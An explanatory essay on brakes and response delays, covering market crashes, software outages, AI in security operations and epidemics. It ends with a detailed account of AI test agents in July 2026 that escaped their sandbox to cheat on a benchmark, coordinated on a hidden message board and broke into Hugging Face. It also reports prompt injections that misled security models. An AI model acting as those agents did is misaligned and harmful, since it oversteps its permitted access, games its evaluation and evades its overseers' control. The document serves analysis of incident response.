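US share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European debt. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, traces the crash to one large sale. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, although the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

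High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts and soon began passing them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price dropped by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

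The exchange's brake stopped trading at 2:45:28. In its testimony, CME Group said the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, far too fast for anyone to intervene. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

Other brakes made things worse in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check the data. The futures pause had kept buyers and sellers together by stopping everyone in that market at once, but the firms' own pauses removed buyers from a market that was still running. Some of these firms stayed out. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least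 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level.

### What the pause achieved

CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with letting buyers return, though it has an interest in praising its own brake. The timing supports this, because the futures price stopped falling at that moment. After the pause, the fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising, so an end to its selling can't explain the recovery. More likely, a shortage of buyers had caused the final plunge, and the pause gave buyers time to come back.

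But this was a single crash, and nobody knows whether bargain hunters would have returned without the pause. The brake also did little for individual shares, some of which traded at absurd prices for several minutes afterwards. Those prices recovered once people checked their data and systems.

A separate market-wide brake was not triggered because it required a 10 per cent fall and the market had fallen 9 per cent, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2022). Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because under the rules of the time the threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

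### The rules added later

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trading pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. HousingWire reported that the pause would apply on all exchanges at once, so trading could not continue elsewhere. But a single mistaken trade could trigger it, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with price bands, which block trades outside a permitted range and pause trading in the share only if it can't return to that range within 15 seconds.

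| Brake | What it measures | Threshold | Action | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini pause, as of 2010 | Price move that standing orders would cause | 6 index points | No trades for 5 seconds | Auction |
| Price bands for single shares | Whether the share can trade within its permitted range | 15 seconds without such a trade | 5-minute pause | Auction on the share's main exchange |
| Market-wide halt, revised in 2012 | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | 7, 13 or 20 per cent | 15-minute halt, or the rest of the day at 20 per cent | Each exchange's own reopening procedure |

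The price bands needed several changes. On 24 August 2015 some shares restarted at inaccurate prices and paused again, so the exchanges changed the restart rule. Trading now resumes only after an auction on the share's main exchange, and if the auction doesn't produce a price, it runs longer and accepts a wider range of prices. Another problem was that the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day. More than a fifth of all pauses and near-pauses came in the five minutes after the bands narrowed, some only because traders had not yet updated their offers. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) ended the double width and made the bands permanent. It cites a study by SEC economists that found, using some methods, that the bands reduced brief extreme price swings more than the 2010 pauses had.

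The revised market-wide halt first stopped trading in March 2020, on four days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, exchange staff and regulators opened a conference call before the market reached the threshold and stayed on it until trading had fully resumed. The software promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, but about 5,000 options trades still went through and the exchanges had to cancel them. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence on this inconclusive but saw no sign that the halts had done harm.

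### Knight Capital, 2012

The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had no automatic brake on a faulty program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on that server. The old function was supposed to stop buying or selling once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the code that counted the shares traded in 2005 and never tested the function again.

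When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

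While the staff looked for the cause, the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Adam Banks had ordered a shutdown at Maersk before he knew what was wrong, but Knight tried to diagnose the fault first and lost money every minute it did so.

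Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, but the firm lacked a simple automatic brake to stop trading when it exceeded that limit. By the end Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady pace, Knight would have passed the limit in about one second. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group, and the law had required it to have controls of this kind since July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had checked that its existing controls worked, but never asked what would happen if this system malfunctioned.

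### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

Knight lacked a fast way to stop its own software. CrowdStrike could quickly update the software protecting its customers' computers, and in July 2024 one of those updates disabled millions of them. The company's security program watches for attacks and needs frequent updates to recognise new ones. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of sending updates. New versions of the program go through extensive tests and reach customers in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of new attack methods went out through a faster channel, which had no staged release and didn't let customers delay updates.

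On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent a faulty description through the fast channel. A checking program should have rejected it, but a bug in that program let it through. Windows computers crashed when they loaded the description. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices, roughly 40 times as many computers as WannaCry encrypted. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Microsoft published instructions for manual repair and sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows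 installations were back online by 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July.

An update that reaches every customer within minutes can stop a new attack almost everywhere, but a mistake in it spreads just as far before anyone can react. CrowdStrike has since promised to send these updates in stages as well, starting with a small test group, and to give customers more control over when they install them.

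Releasing an update in stages delays it. Suppose the first stage reaches 1 per cent of computers and the company then waits 30 minutes. If it notices the crashes by then, a fault like the one in July disables 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But if the update is meant to stop a worm as fast as Code Red, which doubled every 23 minutes, the number of infected machines multiplies by about two and a half during the wait. That may be acceptable. Against a worm like Slammer, an update delayed by 30 minutes is useless, so the defence has to be in place and tested before the attack.

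### Setting the threshold

A brake can stop something harmless or fail to stop something harmful. A lower threshold causes more false stops and fewer missed ones. The average yearly cost is

*f × F + a × m × M*

where *f* is the number of false stops a year and *F* is the cost of each, *a* is the number of real attacks a year, *m* is the share of attacks that the brake misses, and *M* is the cost of a missed attack.

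Take an invented company that faces one serious attack every two years and loses $20 million if nothing stops it. With no brake, it loses $10 million a year on average. It can set a brake's threshold at three levels:

| Threshold | False stops a year | Attacks missed | Yearly cost if a false stop costs $50,000 | Yearly cost if a false stop costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 5 per cent | $5.5 million | $1.0 million |
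| Middle | 20 | 20 per cent | $3.0 million | $2.1 million |
| High | 2 | 60 per cent | $6.1 million | $6.0 million |

If a false stop costs $50,000, the middle threshold is best. If the company cuts that cost to $5,000 by finding a way to restart quickly, it should choose the low threshold, and its total cost falls by two thirds. A good restart rule therefore makes a brake safer and lets its owner use it sooner. The exchanges' brakes fit this pattern. A move of 0.6 per cent was enough to trigger a five-second pause, but a 15-minute halt of the whole market takes a fall of 7 per cent.

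The formula treats false stops as separate events, which is wrong for a brake that many organisations share. A hundred companies that each lose an hour on different days can help each other or send their customers elsewhere. If they all stop in the same hour, as in the CrowdStrike outage, none of them has capacity to spare. The harm from a false stop then rises faster than the number of organisations it affects, which is a reason to avoid giving one supplier a switch that can stop them all.

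### Letting AI stop an attack

Few security teams let AI act alone. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, reports in *Cybersecurity Operations* that 14 per cent of survey respondents said AI could take some measures on its own, while 70 per cent required a person's approval. Executives may overestimate their systems' authority, since 18 per cent of them believed their AI could act without approval, compared with 9 per cent of security architects.

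Other surveys suggest that use has grown faster than trust. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79 per cent of security teams used AI or machine learning, but only 36 per cent had made it part of a defined workflow. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a separate SANS survey of 536 professionals, in which 63 per cent saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up sharply from a year earlier. False alarms were a common complaint. The software company Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* adds that 39 per cent had adopted automated incident response. That is well above Darktrace's 14 per cent, probably because the higher figure includes systems that follow fixed rules or wait for approval.

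The main argument for automation is speed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared people and software in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes but stopped only 17. It also cut the alerts that people had to review from 76 a day to six.

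CrowdStrike reports that the average intruder reaches a second machine in 29 minutes, so about half of the human responses would have come too late to prevent that. But the automatic system let more attacks through, and about two of its 16 actions a day were wrong. At that rate, the simulated company would face more than 700 false stops a year, costing about $3.7 million even at $5,000 each. A team could use both methods, with software acting at once on the clearest cases and people reviewing the rest, though people would still do most of the work. The simulated company also had better records than most real companies.

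Canale also tested whether a language model could decide which alerts people don't need to see. The model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks it was shown. Attackers could make it dismiss more of them by writing an innocent explanation into data it would read. The results improved when fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to people. With these rules, Google's Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge in three simulated companies, but it dismissed four attacks in a further three companies.

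AI models with the power to act have tended to act too much. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models tools to disconnect machines, block websites and reset accounts, and ran each through 40 simulated attacks of up to 15 steps. GPT-5.2 acted in every attack, on average at step 4, and made mistakes in 82.5 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted later, at about step 11, and made mistakes in 45 per cent, but it contained nothing in more than a third of the attacks. When they acted, all four models correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless targets, usually because they had not first checked reliable evidence about them.

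Much stronger models have replaced these four, so the error rates are probably out of date. The scoring may also have encouraged haste, since it limited the penalty for wrong actions and lowered the models' scores for every step. A more lasting problem is that attackers can try to trigger the brake. Barnes hid misleading instructions in emails and logs, and the most effective kind worked in 15 to 25 per cent of cases. An attacker who can make a company disconnect its own servers can take them offline without breaking them. In the cost formula, *f* would then depend partly on the attacker.

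Some designs limit what a language model can decide. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) has it write database queries, summaries and draft reports, while a separately trained program chooses from a short list of containment actions. The paper argues that this choice should not depend on generated text, because disconnecting a machine may interrupt the business and still only push the attacker to another machine. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the language model chooses the action from an approved list, and ordinary software turns that choice into a command and checks every detail. This prevents the model from inventing a dangerous command, but it can still choose the wrong action.

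The harm from a mistaken automatic action depends on what the action does. If software wrongly disconnects an office laptop, someone can reconnect it in minutes, so the software can reasonably act alone. In a factory or a power network, the same kind of mistake could cut off a sensor or stop a controller and put people in danger. Setting the threshold for action as low as for a laptop would be reckless there, and a person should usually approve the action first, even if the delay gives the attack several more minutes.

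## What disease outbreaks show about delay

In a disease outbreak, people have to make almost every decision, because no software can isolate a patient or close a school. Outbreaks therefore show how fast institutions act without automated controls. Epidemiologists have worked out how late a response can come and still work, and much of their theory applies to computer worms.

### The reproduction number

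The basic reproduction number, *R₀*, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune yet. If *R₀* is 2, each round of cases is at first twice as large as the one before. The average falls as some people become immune and others change their behaviour, and this new average is called the effective reproduction number, *Rₑ*.

An outbreak shrinks only if *Rₑ* is below one, so that each round of cases is smaller than the last. A single case then leads, on average, to a total of

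*1 + Rₑ + Rₑ² + … = 1 / (1 − Rₑ)*

cases, including itself. That is two cases if *Rₑ* is 0.5, but ten if it is 0.9. A response that only just brings *Rₑ* below one can still leave a long outbreak.

The speed of an outbreak also depends on the generation time, *T*, which is the average time between a person becoming infected and infecting others. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) gives the doubling time as roughly (ln 2) *T* / (*R₀* − 1). With an *R₀* of 3, cases double about every three days if the generation time is nine days, and about every day if the generation time is three days.

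The same rule gives the time limit for blacklisting machines infected by a worm. At Code Red's rate of spread, responders would have had to block each infected machine within about 33 minutes on average.

A small outbreak can also die out by luck, even with an *R₀* above one, but the chance of this soon becomes very small. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* examines a smallpox outbreak that began with a laboratory leak in Birmingham, England, in 1966. After about nine infections, the chance that it would end by itself was below 0.1 per cent. Doctors recognised the disease only around the 45th case, because Britain had eliminated smallpox and they were not expecting it. After a second leak in 1978, doctors quickly isolated the first patient and the only other person infected.

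### Spread before symptoms

Without a vaccine or treatment, health workers have two main tools. They can isolate people who have symptoms, and they can trace and quarantine those people's contacts. Both start with someone who is visibly ill. Fraser and colleagues therefore introduced a second number, *θ*, the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. If health workers isolate a share *ε* of patients as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number falls from *R₀* to

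*R₀ (1 − ε + εθ)*

With perfect isolation, *ε* is 1 and this becomes *R₀θ*. The outbreak then shrinks only if

*θ < 1 / R₀*

which means that people must infect fewer than one other person, on average, before they fall ill.

| Disease | *R₀* | Share of spread before symptoms | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Under 11 per cent | Isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | Up to 20 per cent | Isolation and contact tracing are enough |
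| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50 per cent | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80 per cent | Neither would have achieved much early on |

SARS, a severe lung disease, killed at least 800 people in 2003 before health workers contained it. Patients carried little virus in the first days of illness, and the amount peaked five to ten days after symptoms began, so hospitals had time to isolate them. With an *R₀* of 3 and a *θ* of 11 per cent, isolating 90 per cent of patients would reduce the reproduction number to 0.6, while isolating 75 per cent would reduce it to almost exactly one.

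Influenza, by contrast, can spread before symptoms appear. If 40 per cent of transmission happens before symptoms and *R₀* is 3, even perfect isolation leaves a reproduction number of 1.2, so the outbreak would still grow. These inputs are rough, since the 40 per cent estimate relies partly on an unpublished Soviet experiment. An outbreak with an *R₀* of 2 would shrink under perfect isolation, but only if patients isolated themselves as soon as symptoms appeared. Fraser and colleagues point out that someone who falls ill at work may stay until the end of the day, which is a substantial delay for a disease this fast.

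Delaying isolation has the same effect as a higher *θ*, because patients infect more people first. In Hong Kong, SARS patients still waited two days or more to enter hospital late in the outbreak, and the response could still succeed despite this delay only because patients became most infectious later. Contact tracing can recover some of the lost time by reaching people before they have symptoms. In the model, it reduced transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90 per cent effective.

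The value of *θ* can also change during an outbreak. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate that between a third and a half of COVID-19 transmission came from people who did not yet have symptoms. According to the paper, this share should rise when isolation improves, because isolation mainly prevents infections from people who are visibly ill. A rising share can therefore be a sign that the response is working.

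### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target for outbreak responses. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one day and complete seven early actions within another seven days. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up coordination, but the country does not have to contain the outbreak by then. According to Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*, earlier assessments covered whether a country had a laboratory or a surveillance system, not how quickly it had dealt with its last outbreak.

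*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* has since covered a much larger set in Thailand.

| | Five countries, 2018–22 | Thailand, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
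| Events | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54 per cent (median 6 days) | 85 per cent (median 0 days) |
| Notified within 1 day | 71 per cent (median 0 days) | 73 per cent (median 0 days) |
| Early actions done within 7 days | 49 per cent (median 8 days) | 83 per cent (median 2 days) |
| Met all three parts | 27 per cent | 50 per cent |

The difference between the columns does not prove that countries have become faster. Thailand assessed every event that met its national criteria, while officials in the five countries chose which events to include and judged their own performance.

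In the five countries, officials took a first action within a day of notification in 80 per cent of events, but took all seven early actions within a week in fewer than half. Detection was late most often because health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification was late most often because whoever had found the outbreak did not report it to the right authority. Shortages of money and supplies, or waits for laboratory results, slowed the responses. Some of these delays are easy to shorten. Bochner and colleagues cite a Nigerian fund that released money for early investigations and cut the median time to respond from six days to two.

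Officials also responded faster to diseases they feared. They completed the early actions in a median of three days for haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa, but 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles. None of the ten vaccine-preventable outbreaks met the full target. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* reports a similar pattern in other data, where 23 per cent of vaccine-preventable outbreaks met the target, compared with 40 per cent of other outbreaks.

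Some delays happen before any institution is involved. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarises studies of 1,680 outbreaks in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia. The most widespread problem was patients seeking care late, which happened in every country except Liberia.

Health agencies also have to pick out real outbreaks from many alerts, as security teams do with attacks. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that South Sudan received 414,057 alerts after adopting the target in August 2023, verified 7 per cent of them and confirmed nine outbreaks. That is about one outbreak for every 46,000 alerts, though the alerts also covered accidents and pollution.

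### Ebola in 2014 and 2026

In West Africa, Ebola spread for about three months before anyone identified it. The first known patient, a young child in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. The World Health Organization (WHO) announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014, when Guinea had reported 49 cases. It declared an international emergency 138 days later, on 8 August. By then the affected countries had reported about 1,700 cases, and the total had doubled five times since the announcement. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths.

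Laboratories had already identified the virus, so the long delay between March and August was a failure of decision-making. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, which reviewed WHO's response, reported in July 2015 that experienced staff had sent warnings, but these either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them. The panel also blamed WHO's lack of emergency capacity, a culture that discouraged open criticism and risk-taking, and a hope that diplomacy would be enough. Governments had reason to play down the outbreak, because other countries often impose travel and trade bans on those that report outbreaks openly.

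In 2026 the decision came much faster. Officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo learned on 5 May of an illness killing unusually many people in Ituri province, according to the ICIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda global emergency* (2026). On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, according to Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*. But officials had counted 246 suspected cases by 15 May, so the virus had probably been spreading for weeks before the first alert.

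The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. The country had 363 confirmed cases on 2 June and 5,514 by 22 August, which made this the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). Confirmed cases doubled about every three weeks between those dates. The next doubling took nearly three months. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November.

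By Fraser and colleagues' rule, Ebola should be fairly easy to control, because patients are most infectious late in the illness and after death. But health workers have to reach them first, and 452 of the 720 deaths reported over three weeks in the autumn happened outside treatment centres. If health workers isolated only the remaining 37 per cent of patients, the outbreak would shrink only if *R₀* were below about 1.6, even if nobody spread the virus before showing symptoms. Armed conflict keeps response teams out of some areas, and no licensed vaccine exists for this virus.

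Uganda controlled the same virus. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, trace the country's first case to a border crossing on 8 May. The health system recorded the outbreak on 14 May, notified the authorities the same day and completed the early response actions two days later. Officials appointed an incident commander within three hours of the laboratory confirming the virus. By 8 July Uganda had confirmed 20 cases. Fifteen of the patients had caught the virus in the Congo and five in Uganda. The 20 patients had therefore infected an average of 0.25 others each in Uganda.

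The six-day detection time makes Uganda look somewhat faster than it was, because the count starts at the border and officials had informal warning of suspected cases in Ituri. The first patient also spent three days at a private hospital in Kampala before the authorities knew. Health workers had learned to look for bleeding, but most patients had fever and stomach symptoms. About half of the people who took part in the review worked for the health ministry, so they had a reason to judge it favorably. The low number of local infections still suggests that the response worked. Kayiwa and colleagues credit almost two decades of Ebola outbreaks, during which Uganda built trained teams, mobile laboratories and emergency stocks.

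*Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*, by Hsu and Zee, uses a simple model to show that a well-prepared country can withstand a large epidemic next door. In one simulation, a disease infected all one billion people in one country but only about 100,000 of the 100 million in another, where the reproduction number was 0.89. This protection can fail if imported cases overwhelm the hospitals. In a second simulation, medical care got worse once a few thousand people were ill at once, and infections then rose sharply.

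### The cost of a week in 2020

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated the harm caused by a short delay early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their model simulated the disease in every US county, with travellers carrying it between counties. They adjusted the infection rates until the model matched reported cases and deaths up to 3 May 2020. Then they reran it with the spring's fall in infection rates starting on 8 March instead of 15 March.

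In that simulation, the country had 601,667 (53 per cent) fewer confirmed cases and 32,335 (49 per cent) fewer deaths by 3 May, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*. Deaths around New York were 78 per cent lower. An early draft of the study estimated that acting two weeks sooner would have prevented about 89 per cent of deaths nationwide.

If control measures stop exponential growth, delaying them by a week multiplies the harm by the outbreak's weekly growth factor. The New York estimate implies a weekly factor of about 4.5, which means the outbreak doubled about every three days. A German model gives a similar rate. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports that moving the start of social distancing by five days in that model changed the number of cases at least threefold.

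The US estimate assumes that people would have changed their behaviour just as much on 8 March, when fewer people had died and the danger was less obvious. It also stops on 3 May, so earlier measures might only have postponed some deaths. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the draft, objects that the model treats all measures as one, so it cannot show which worked. It adds that the results apply mainly to large cities.

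*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of these orders typically shifted the peak of cases and deaths by only about a day, which seems to suggest that delay did little harm. But regions that acted especially late took much longer to reach their peak. The study also measured when the peak came, not how many people died, so it does not refute the estimate that a week's delay led to many more deaths.

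Case counts made the timing harder to judge, because they reflected infections from a week or more earlier. When Pei and colleagues simulated lifting the measures in May, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks while infections were already rising again. An official who relied on those counts would have thought the decision was safe.

### How far the comparison with software holds

Fraser and colleagues' rule applies to software if the first alert that someone acts on counts as the first symptom. An attacker can deliberately delay that alert, as the SolarWinds intruders did, which makes such an attack more like HIV than SARS. If every victim takes 14 days to notice the intrusion, the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases, disconnecting victims on discovery cannot contain a threat that spreads from each victim to more than one other in that time. Responders would also need to trace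 contacts by checking every system that a victim's computers had connected to, without waiting for an alert there.

The effect of delay follows the same mathematics in both fields, but on very different timescales. The week's delay in New York allowed slightly more than two doublings, which took Slammer 19 seconds. Practice can shorten human decisions to hours, as it did in Uganda, and WHO expects countries to activate an emergency operations centre within two hours of detecting an emergency. Code Red doubled five times in two hours. The full 7-1-7 target allows 15 days, so it would be little use against either worm.

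Many diseases leave survivors immune for a while, which slows the epidemic, but a cleaned computer is as vulnerable as before until someone installs a patch. Once a patch exists, though, its maker can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost, while Bundibugyo virus, which scientists have known about since 2007, still has no licensed vaccine. Responders can also disconnect or erase a computer with far less hesitation than they would confine a person.

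Distance protects computers from worms much less than it protects people from viruses. A virus needs a traveller to carry it to another country, which gives border staff a chance to notice it. Hsu and Zee point out that worms have no equivalent of travel, because an infected machine stays where it is and attacks others over the internet. The closest equivalent to a border is a firewall around a local network, and a worm that gets through can spread very quickly inside.

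Biological viruses evolve, but a human attacker can also study the response and plan around it. Conficker's author released a new version within days of the working group's announcement. Fraser and colleagues suggested estimating *R₀* and *θ* from the first few hundred cases of a new disease and choosing control measures accordingly. During a cyber attack those estimates could soon be wrong, because the attacker can change how fast the program spreads and how long it stays hidden.

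## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, day by day

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person directed the attack. The agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Both companies published timelines that record many events to the minute, so most steps in the response can be timed.

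The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and did not copy themselves. They controlled small programs they had placed on other companies' machines. OpenAI could have halted every agent by stopping the tests. The incident is therefore evidence about how fast people respond to AI agents, but not about how they would cope with AI that copies itself.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to find out whether its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got software packages from one shared service, Artifactory. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these often looked for ways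 to cheat.

Agents had begun misusing Artifactory weeks earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the board. But in early July, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response still did not know the board existed.

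On Saturday 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged scanning inside the research network. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and correctly concluded that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The technical report gives no reason for this advice. Hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the scanning may have seemed normal. But stopping one run would have been a minor setback, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

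### Shutdown and restart, 5–8 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Staff trying to restore it found signs of a break-in and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

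This quick response fixed the service but didn't change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through it again by a different route. That afternoon they set up a new message board, using a different method. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when the first board existed.

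The agents then quickly shared their discoveries with each other. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Someone checking the logs once a day would have missed the board's fastest growth.

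### The weekend at Hugging Face

Several agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. On 9 July the agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On 10 July they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public.

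The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for 22:43 and 14:14, which come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A worker here is a program that processes the datasets users upload, and a cluster is a group of machines that run as one system.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain secret credentials from a Hugging Face worker |
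| 05:04 | They share the credentials on the message board |
| 16:07 | They run their first command on a worker |
| 17:58 | They have commands running on several workers |
| 22:43 | They gain administrator rights over several clusters |
| Sunday 12 July, 17:28 | They download a large private dataset to OpenAI's test environment |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | They copy private source code |
| 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off their network access |

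OpenAI says the agents went from a single worker to administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. If the time noze reports is right, they gained the most important rights in about half that time.

The agents took up to two hours to get from the first worker to others, about four times as long as CrowdStrike's average for criminal intruders. The volume of activity was more unusual. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including 7,677 on the Saturday alone, an average of one every 11 seconds across the whole day. Most of the actions failed, which gave defenders thousands of weak signals to sort through and hid the few actions that mattered.

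The agents caused little lasting damage, mostly because they did not try to. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*) that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it only simulated the action. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would have had the same access for the rest of the weekend.

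### When Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's alert system caught the attack but did not page the on-call team. The company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the break-in. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, says the system did not rate the result as serious enough for a page and calls this a failure of escalation, not detection. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, adds on SANS's website that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

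In its disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face did not say when the first alert arrived or when a person acted on it, but wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, which was 10:14 a.m. in New York and 4:14 p.m. in Paris, where the company has offices. A person therefore probably acted on Monday. If nobody is on call, an alert that arrives early on Saturday morning goes unanswered for about 50 hours, until the working day starts on Monday.

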